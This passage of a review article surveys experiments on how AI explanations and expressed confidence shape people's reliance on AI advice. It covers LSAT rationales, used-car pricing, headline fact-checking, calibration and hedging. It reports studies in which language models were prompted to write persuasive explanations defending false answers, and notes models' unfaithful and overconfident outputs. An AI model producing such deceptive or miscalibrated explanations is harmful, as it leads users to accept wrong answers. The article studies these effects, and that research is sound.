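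The model's rationale improved both rates, and only the students who read it did better than the model would have done alone (60%). Their advantage in overall accuracy is statistically significant, but the evidence on recovery is weaker. Each group had 20 students, who each saw four wrong answers, so the recovery rates of 27.5% and 47.5% are 22 and 38 out of 80. The p-value for that difference would be about 0.02 if a student's four responses had a correlation of 0.1 with one another, and about 0.06 if the correlation were 0.3. Cohen and colleagues tested only whether recovery differed somewhere among the four groups, and they report the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which is probably a copying error. The wrong answers also all came from the same four questions, so one or two unconvincing rationales could account for much of the increase.

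Oddly, the experts' rationales helped much less. They came from an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who had shortened a commercial study guide's explanations of right answers and written the explanations of wrong ones themselves. The model's rationale assessed each of the four options in a sentence or two, so a student looking at a wrong answer also read an assessment of the right one. Many of the students were probably reading in a second language, since the researchers paid in shekels and required sufficient English. A plain restatement of every option may have helped them understand the question, whether or not it helped them judge the advice.

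In a second task, Cohen and colleagues had 100 students solve visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern from eight options. Students who read explanations by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with 84.2% of its right answers but recovered from 16.2% of its wrong ones, the lowest rate of any group. Students who saw probabilities from a different AI system recovered from 37.5% of its wrong answers. The differences between groups were not significant (p = 0.055 for recovery), and the researchers had picked the puzzles separately for each group, so some groups may have had harder ones.

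In a smaller experiment with the same kind of puzzle, 27 students saw the AI's answer and then an explanation, which was either text written by a model or a heatmap of the image. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence stayed flat after the answer and rose after the explanation.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems better than visual ones. But the two tasks also differed in what the model had to write. For the puzzles, it had to explain only its top choice.

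### Used cars and obscure facts

The experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* was larger and gave a less hopeful result. Its 240 participants, all with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, judged whether the asking prices in German car listings were reasonable or too high. They saw photographs, technical specifications and a verdict from GPT-5.1, which was right for 75% of the listings. Half the participants also read the model's explanation.

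People followed right advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, which is not a reliable difference. Overall accuracy rose by about three percentage points, which was significant on the preregistered one-sided test (p = 0.025). The gain came from agreeing more often with a model that was usually right. Taken at face value, these rates imply that the explanations would not have helped if the model had been right about less than a third of the listings.

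In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 American adults eight general-knowledge questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants had help from Theta, a fictional language model that was right half the time. Theta's answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. To produce the explanations, the researchers asked ChatGPT why the right answer was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct.

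| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

*Agreement with Theta's answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment.*

Without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones (top row). This is because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer tended to look more plausible.

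Kim and colleagues found that explanations raised agreement with Theta by 11 percentage points when it was right and by 5 when it was wrong, and they conclude that explanations increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. They do not report a significant difference between the two increases, and agreement with wrong answers had less room to rise.

Sources alone lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points. Yet when people were given links, they opened one only 26% of the time, and 189 of the 308 people never opened any. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful. They still got most of these questions wrong, although the linked pages were mostly accurate. When Theta gave an explanation as well as sources, agreement with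 its wrong answers went back up from 68.2% to 76.9%.

### Explanations that defend a false verdict

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when someone uses a model to mislead. In the experiment, 589 Americans rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict, either alone or with an explanation, and could then revise their ratings.

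The researchers gave GPT-3, an early language model, each headline and had it complete both "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because", so one of the two explanations had to defend a false verdict. They generated several of each and kept those that were closest to the headline and least repetitive, as a careful propagandist might.

False verdicts misled people even without an explanation. Adding an explanation raised people's belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered their belief in true headlines by a further 0.72 points. Both effects were statistically significant.

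Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations persuade people more than honest ones do. This conclusion is less certain, because they measured persuasion by how many points people's ratings moved. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move only one point towards an honest verdict but three points towards a deceptive one. Using the weight of advice would have corrected for this.

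Some explanations were logically invalid, meaning that the verdict would not follow even if everything in the explanation were true. These increased belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less than valid explanations did. They were no less effective at making people doubt true headlines; the estimated difference favored the invalid explanations but was not statistically significant. So people may sometimes notice a gap in the logic, but this experiment doesn't show that they do so reliably.

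Reasoning skill and self-reported knowledge gave little protection against deceptive explanations. People who did well on puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem were not significantly harder to mislead, and the explanations slightly increased belief in false headlines among people who considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic.

### Whether the reader can check the reasons

These results may depend on how much of an explanation the reader can check. An LSAT question gives the reader everything she needs to test an argument, as did the reasoning problems on which human arguments worked so well. Someone judging a used car can confirm the mileage mentioned in the explanation, but the listing does not show what similar cars sell for. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* offers this interpretation of its own results, citing Fok and Weld's argument that explanations are most useful when people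 can use them to verify the answer.

Kim and colleagues' experiment contains a small test of the idea. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. Participants could notice the contradiction without knowing anything about Brazil. They agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it did not.

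Participants agreed with about 73% of wrong answers that had no explanation. An explanation that visibly contradicted its answer was no longer persuasive, but it did little to lower agreement below that level, and most people still accepted the answer. The contradictions were accidental and occurred on only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways too.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose readers who couldn't check the answers themselves. They recruited 125 people who had finished high school and gave each eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants judged whether DeepSeek R1's answer to each problem was correct, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Half of the model's answers were correct.

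R1 is a reasoning model, which generates a long text called a reasoning trace before it answers. Some participants saw this trace or a summary of it. Others saw an explanation that a different model wrote afterwards, giving reasons either for the answer or both for and against it.

| Shown with the model's answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
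| Explanation in favour | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |

*Calculated from the precision and recall that Palod and colleagues report.*

An explanation in favour of the answer raised acceptance of right answers by 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by 5. The gap between the two acceptance rates was 21 points when people saw either arguments for and against or the reasoning trace, compared with 8 points when they saw only the answer. These figures don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The arguments for and against widened the gap by making people accept fewer wrong answers, whereas the trace made them accept more right ones.

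Even these differences could be due to chance. Each group made fewer than 200 judgments, and overall accuracy ranged only from 54% to 60%. If every judgment were independent, a six-point difference between two groups would still arise by chance about one time in five.

Still, the result for two-sided arguments suggests another reason the LSAT rationales worked. They also discussed the alternatives, which gave readers some grounds for rejecting the advice. An experimenter could separate this effect from that of checkability by keeping the questions the same and varying whether the model explains only its own answer or every option.

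The visual puzzles show that even readers who have the materials to check an explanation also need the skill and the willingness to make the effort. Students could see every panel, but another group had solved only about a quarter of the puzzles without help. To check an explanation, the students had to match each sentence to shapes on the screen and then work out whether the rule it described was the right one.

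An explanation can also reduce that effort. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people assess an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims. One was that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. The system judged half of the claims correctly. Everyone could click to open the two documents behind each verdict before choosing whether to use the verdict or "do more research".

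People who saw no explanation used 72.8% of right verdicts and 35.5% of wrong ones. Those who read an explanation of the verdict used 76.1% and 39.5%, and those who read why the system was uncertain used 71.4% and 32.1%. None of the differences between groups was significant.

All three groups were fairly selective, with gaps of 37 to 39 percentage points between right and wrong verdicts. The gap was about 12 points for people who read explanations in the used-car experiment, and at most 21 points in Palod and colleagues' experiment. The documents may explain the larger gaps, but the experiment cannot establish this because every group had them. Rejecting a wrong verdict was also easy, since participants did not have to supply a better one.

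When participants saw no explanation, 83% of them opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% to 57% when they saw one. The reduced checking did no measurable harm, perhaps because the explanations were often decent summaries of the documents. Some participants also reported that an explanation had helped them spot an error in the system's logic. An explanation that misreported the documents would be more dangerous, because people who relied on it would be less likely to discover the mistake.

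Some errors are also harder to see than others. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read chains of reasoning into which researchers had introduced flaws. Their trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion, even when the reasoning was flawed. They were worst at noticing omissions, which, unlike contradictions, are not visible in the text and can be noticed only by a reader who knows what should have been there. Some of the auditors who received an expert's incomplete advice also had difficulty noticing what was missing.

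### How a model's reasons differ from a person's

A human advisor usually has to do some work to build a detailed argument, and may lose credibility if it turns out to be bad, so a detailed argument is some evidence that the advisor has thought about the question. But a language model can produce one in seconds. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that models also present fabricated content in the same fluent language as facts, which makes errors hard to detect.

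Readers who take detail as a sign of care would give a model's reasons too much credit. None of these experiments tests whether readers do this, but a researcher could by giving everyone the same reasons and varying how much work people think went into them.

A model can also appear to corroborate itself, because it can easily produce several opinions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, half of the participants saw two extra verdicts from the model, one based only on the photographs and one only on the specifications. When these agreed, participants who saw them followed more of the model's right advice than those who didn't (80.0% against 70.8%), but overrode less of its wrong advice (25.0% against 37.5%). When the verdicts disagreed, showing them made almost no difference.

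The researchers had chosen the listings so that the model's overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed. Agreement therefore didn't make the advice more likely to be right, but people treated it as confirmation. Two human appraisers who agreed would give a buyer better grounds for confidence, provided they had reached their opinions independently.

A model can also write an argument for almost any answer on request. People can do this too, but an advisor who wants to be helpful normally argues for what he believes. If a model can write equally convincing arguments for right and wrong answers, a convincing argument is no evidence that its answer is right.

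This difference has the most direct evidence. Kim's and Danry's teams both asked models to defend wrong answers, and people found the results persuasive. Danry's team also found no significant differences between the honest and deceptive explanations in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity, so readers could not have used those features to tell them apart. But neither team compared the models' misleading explanations with ones written by people, so the experiments don't show whether models are better than people at arguing for false answers.

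The reasons a model gives may not be the ones that led to its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes three qualities of an explanation. It is plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, useful if it helps them achieve their goal, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation that is plausible but not faithful may give people unjustified confidence or hide the cause of an error.

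Many users don't distinguish between the reasons a language model gives and how it reached its answer. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT to answer questions. Nine thought its responses included a more or less faithful account of how it had reached its answers, often because the response went step by step or cited sources. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected the idea.

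Human advisors can also be unfaithful in this sense, for example when they judge by intuition and make up reasons afterwards. This makes no difference if the argument can be checked, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the advisor found it. It matters when the reader cannot check the answer and uses the explanation to judge how the advisor reached it. For example, a patient may trust a model's recommendation because the explanation mentions her kidney disease, even though the model would have recommended the same drug to anyone.

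Palod and colleagues come closest to testing whether faithfulness affects reliance. Participants responded almost identically to R1's own reasoning trace and to a defence of the answer that another model wrote afterwards. They accepted 76% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones when shown the trace, and 75% and 58% when shown the defence. But the study does not compare faithful explanations with unfaithful ones, because a reasoning trace may also misrepresent how the model computed its answer.

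Palod and colleagues also cite work by Sharma and colleagues, in which users rated answers with unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as answers with genuine ones when they saw the two kinds separately. This suggests that people can't recognise an unfaithful explanation by reading it. It does not show whether they would rely on the advice less if they were told that the model had reached its answer in another way.

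## Confidence expressed by AI advisors

A reader who cannot check a model's reasons can still go by how confident it sounds, as people do with human advisors. *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009) tested whether this happens with machines by varying an automated aid's stated confidence and its label, much as other researchers had done with human advisors.

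Forty-one students looked for an enemy target in simulated radar images, each visible for one second. A decision aid then put the chance of a target at 75%, 50% or 25%. These estimates were accurate, so 75% of the images rated at 75% contained a target, and likewise for the other two levels. Some students read that the aid was an advanced system with superior test scores, and others read that it was obsolete.

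With clear images, students reported a target on 77%, 52% and 34% of trials, close to the aid's confidence figures, and labelling the aid "expert" or "novice" made no significant difference. The label did make a significant difference with poor images. When the aid was 75% confident, students reported a target on 85% of trials with the "expert" aid and 74% with the "novice" one.

Spain and Bliss treat it as a drawback that students raised more false alarms when the aid was more confident, but when the images were poor, students if anything relied on the confident aid too little. The averages imply that on these trials they reported a target about as often when there was none as when there was one, so they could hardly see the targets. A student in that position does best to report a target every time the aid is 75% sure, which would make her right on 75% of those trials. Students with the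 expert aid were right on about 66% of them, and those with the novice aid on about 62%.

### An AI system that overstates its confidence

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of an AI system's confidence separately from its accuracy. They had 126 people guess which of three cities a photograph showed. Participants then saw an AI system's suggestion and its confidence, and could change their answer. The system was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

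| Average stated confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

*Results for an AI system that was right 70% of the time, from Li and colleagues.*

People followed equally accurate advice much more often when the system expressed more confidence, so the confidence heuristic holds here. They gained most from the advice when the stated confidence matched its accuracy (middle row). Compared with that group, overconfidence raised the rate of adopting wrong advice from 28% to 41%, and underconfidence raised the rate of rejecting right advice from 73% to 83%. These two rates must be calculated over different cases from the adoption rate, because people who reject 73% of right advice cannot adopt 57% of advice that is mostly right. They are therefore useful only for comparing groups within this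 experiment.

Only 26% of participants with the overconfident system recognised that it was overconfident, and only 29% of those with the underconfident system recognised that it was underconfident. Zonca's participants partly corrected for an advisor's general level of confidence, but they had learned the right answer after every trial.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave another 126 people feedback on each practice photograph and told them whether the system was over- or underconfident. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated system then described its confidence correctly, and those with the overconfident system adopted less of its wrong advice. But they lost trust in its predictions, which were as accurate as before, and rejected more of its right advice. Their results did not improve significantly.

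Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, likewise found that people rejected accurate suggestions when the system's confidence was low and miscalibrated. Participants thought the system was more useful when its confidence was well calibrated, but also when its confidence was high. This second effect gives developers a reason to make a system sound confident.

### What people believe about a language model's answers

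Language models usually don't state their confidence as a percentage, so users have to infer it from the wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared the confidence people infer with the model's internal confidence. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, so for multiple-choice questions the researchers used the probability the model gave to its chosen option. For short answers, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

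In Experiment 1, 122 Americans each read a model's answers to 40 questions along with its usual explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Participants never saw the models' internal probabilities.

The researchers measured calibration error and AUC. To calculate the calibration error, they sorted the confidence estimates into bands, took the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each band, and averaged these differences. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

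| Model | Calibration error: model | People, usual explanation | People, matched wording | AUC: model | People, usual explanation | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

*Calibration error (lower is better) and AUC (higher is better), from Steyvers and colleagues. "Matched wording" refers to Experiment 2, described below.*

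People's beliefs about GPT-3.5's accuracy were off by 26 percentage points on average, mostly because they overestimated it. People were barely better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, although the model's internal probabilities separated the two fairly well.

The researchers' choice of questions may partly explain the overestimation. They wanted the model's internal confidence to range evenly from low to high, so they picked an unusually large share of questions on which it was unsure. GPT-4o was right on 85% of the 5,000 trivia questions they started with but only 63% of those that participants saw. Someone who expected it to do as well as usual would have overestimated it. The choice of questions does not explain the low AUC, which doesn't depend on people's general level of confidence.

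In the seven experiments of *Illusions of Confidence in Artificial Systems*, observers consistently thought that AI systems were more confident than people who behaved identically. The difference was smaller for subjective decisions, such as categorising emotions. If this holds for chatbots, a chatbot whose answer contains no sign of confidence will still seem more confident than a person who gave the same answer.

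### Wording and length

In Experiment 2, Steyvers' team had the models present each answer in nine styles, which combined three levels of stated confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) with a long explanation, a short one or none. The long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, the short ones 24 to 34, and the versions without an explanation about nine. Each of the 179 participants saw all nine styles, on different questions.

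The wording strongly affected people's estimates. They were highest for answers worded as sure and lowest for answers worded as not sure, whichever model had written them.

People also believed answers more when they came with a short explanation than with none, and more still when the explanation was long. The extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC, which measures this ability, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data were about four times as likely if length made no difference to the AUC as if it did. A developer could therefore make a model more convincing just by having it write longer explanations.

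Gönül and colleagues found that students changed forecasts about as often after a one-line explanation as after one of four or five lines. Steyvers and colleagues measured belief instead of decisions, and their participants saw explanations of every length and could compare them. Readers who see only long explanations might stop treating length as a sign of quality.

To see what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence, the researchers then kept only the answers where it did, such as those where GPT-3.5's wording was "not sure" and its internal confidence was 65% or less. For these answers, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones (the "matched wording" columns of the table).

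These results are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.65 instead of 0.69, still above 0.59. The prompts also asked each model to explain why it was sure or unsure, so the versions differed in their arguments as well as their tone. But a further experiment, in which the models rewrote their usual explanations in a surer or less sure tone, gave similar results.

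Participants' more accurate beliefs did not improve their answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Matched wording made no difference to this, because most participants knew too little to improve on a doubtful answer. Outside the laboratory, they could have looked up the answer or asked somebody else.

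### Doubt on the right answers and the wrong ones

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested expressions of doubt with 404 people who answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional search engine based on a language model. According to *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), "I'm not sure, but…" reduced reliance when the model was wrong, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty worked less well.

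Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, used recordings of a puzzle game to test whether people respond differently when a model expresses doubt. In the game, a person told the model, GPT-4.1, which pieces to place but could not see its board. The instructions were often ambiguous, and in the selected recordings the model placed the right piece only 36% of the time. The researchers showed 210 people the exchange up to one of the model's messages and asked whether they would accept the move.

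| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, with doubt expressed on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, with doubt based on the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message and the system's board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

*Results from Poelitz and colleagues.*

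The original messages, which often just repeated the instruction, gave people no way to tell right moves from wrong ones (top row). A precise description helped a lot because people could compare it with the instruction. In the third row, the researchers also added an expression of doubt to the descriptions of about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. This cut acceptance of wrong moves by another 21 percentage points and only slightly reduced acceptance of right ones.

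No real system could do this, since that would require knowing which moves were wrong. In the fourth row, the researchers instead added the doubt when the model's estimates were most uncertain. On these moves, the estimates were no better than chance at separating right from wrong. Compared with the description alone, people accepted far fewer right moves and only slightly fewer wrong ones, so the gap between the two rates fell from about 21 points to 10. The badly placed doubt had made people rely less on a description they could have checked.

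Villavicencio and colleagues showed numerical uncertainty instead. Their 192 participants each answered eight medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which got half of the questions wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or highlighting on the words that the model had given low probabilities.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
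|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% |
| Each step | 82.0% | 51.9% |
| Individual words | 88.6% | 57.3% |

*Estimates from Villavicencio and colleagues.*

None of the displays made people significantly more selective. Highlighting individual words, which was meant to point out possible errors, increased agreement overall. The researchers wanted to reproduce what current methods give users, so they did not pick answers on which the uncertainty scores were accurate. The results therefore don't show how people would respond to good scores.

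Scores for each step also reduced checking. People who saw them searched the web less and opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty information. But this display also arranged the argument in a diagram with points for and against the answer, which may have made checking seem unnecessary regardless of the scores.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment with 400 people that tested a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied an answer. Each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but they generally did not make people's reliance more appropriate.

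### People's own confidence

An AI system's confidence may also change how sure people are of their own judgments. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 Americans predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from facts such as age and occupation. They made 40 predictions alone, then 40 in which they saw an AI system's prediction and confidence after giving their own, and finally 40 more alone. The system was right 80% of the time and its confidence averaged 80%. The participants were right 64% of the time.

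In the second stage, participants' confidence in their own predictions moved closer to the system's average confidence. This shift was smaller but still present in the third stage, when participants no longer had the system. Among participants who learned the right answer after every prediction, the shift was weaker and did not persist significantly after the system was removed.

Three quarters of participants in the second stage were overconfident but less confident than the system, so moving towards its 80% confidence widened the gap between their confidence and their accuracy. More accurate participants were slightly more confident at first (a correlation of 0.17), but this correlation had almost disappeared by the third stage (0.03).

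The experiment cannot fully establish that the system's confidence caused people's confidence to move toward it, because everyone worked with the same system. Practice alone might have made people more confident, which would have brought most of them closer to the system's average of 80%. Li and colleagues reply that some people who had been more confident than the system became less so. But people who report unusually high confidence once tend to report lower confidence the next time anyway. Randomly assigning some participants to a system that averaged 60% would show whether the system's confidence was the cause.

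People's confidence moved much closer to the system's after they saw the advice. Among those who received its predictions as advice, average confidence differed from the system's by 7.9 points for first answers and 3.0 points for final ones. This is mostly reasonable, since someone who adopts an answer from a system that is right 80% of the time should be about 80% sure of it.

Other experiments found that AI advice affects people's confidence in themselves or their decisions. Villavicencio's participants were less sure of their own answers when they saw uncertainty scores for the whole answer or for each step. In an experiment that Sun reports, people were about a quarter of a point more confident in their decisions, on a seven-point scale, when the AI system's certainty was high.

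Advice can have this effect even without any statement of confidence. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip. Their second study randomly assigned 300 people to receive either advice from a language model or no advice. Those who received advice became more confident in both the model and themselves. The researchers had removed an important step from each piece of advice. People who chose to get the advice or relied on it wrote more detailed plans, but did not check it thoroughly and missed key information.

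### How well current models express doubt

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, gave 142 factual questions to five models that anyone can download, including Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b, and searched the answers for hedges such as "I think" or "might". The models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedging predicted whether an answer was right with an AUC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance, so even a reader who noticed every hedge would have learned little about which answers to trust.

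The models did no better when the question left out something essential. For example, the researchers replaced a question about which tribe Geronimo led with "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing information or declined to answer about a third of the time. They answered the rest of the time, and 52% of those answers were wrong. They did not hedge wrong answers to incomplete questions significantly more often than wrong answers to complete ones. The instructions asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging.

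More capable models have behaved similarly. When Poelitz and colleagues gave the puzzle instructions to three of them, clarifying questions appeared in 3.5% of turns for GPT-4.1, 16.7% for GPT-5 and 6.2% for GPT-5.5, and hedges appeared in fewer than 1%. Neither study tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026, which may do better.

Asking a model for its confidence can give a more accurate figure than its internal probabilities. GPT-4.1's internal probabilities for its chosen pieces averaged 97%, although it was right only 53% of the time. When the researchers separately asked it how likely each piece was to be the right one, the confidence it stated in its chosen piece averaged 55%. These stated figures were very well calibrated on average, but they were only a rough guide to which moves were wrong (AUC 0.65).

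In other tasks, internal probabilities are the better guide. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that a model's stated confidence was better at predicting whether the model would later commit to its answer or abstain than whether the answer was right. Calibrated internal probabilities were more closely tied to correctness. A developer therefore cannot assume either measure is reliable without testing it on the task.

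Developers can decide how sure a language model sounds, a choice human advisors usually make for themselves. Steyvers' team got sure and unsure versions of the same answer by changing a line in the prompt. They suggest that developers may also cause overconfident wording unintentionally, by training models on people's preferences between answers. If people prefer long, convincing explanations, models will learn to write them whether or not the answer is right. The team also raises the possibility that once a model has given an answer, it tends to continue with text that supports it.

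The developer's choice also affects everyone who uses the model. If a financial advisor exaggerates his confidence, he misleads his own clients, and they may meet other advisors who disagree. Two colleagues who consult the same model may get the same wrong answer, be too confident in it, and then take their agreement as confirmation. But researchers can test a widely used model on thousands of questions and publish how often it is right when it sounds sure, which nobody could do for most human advisors.
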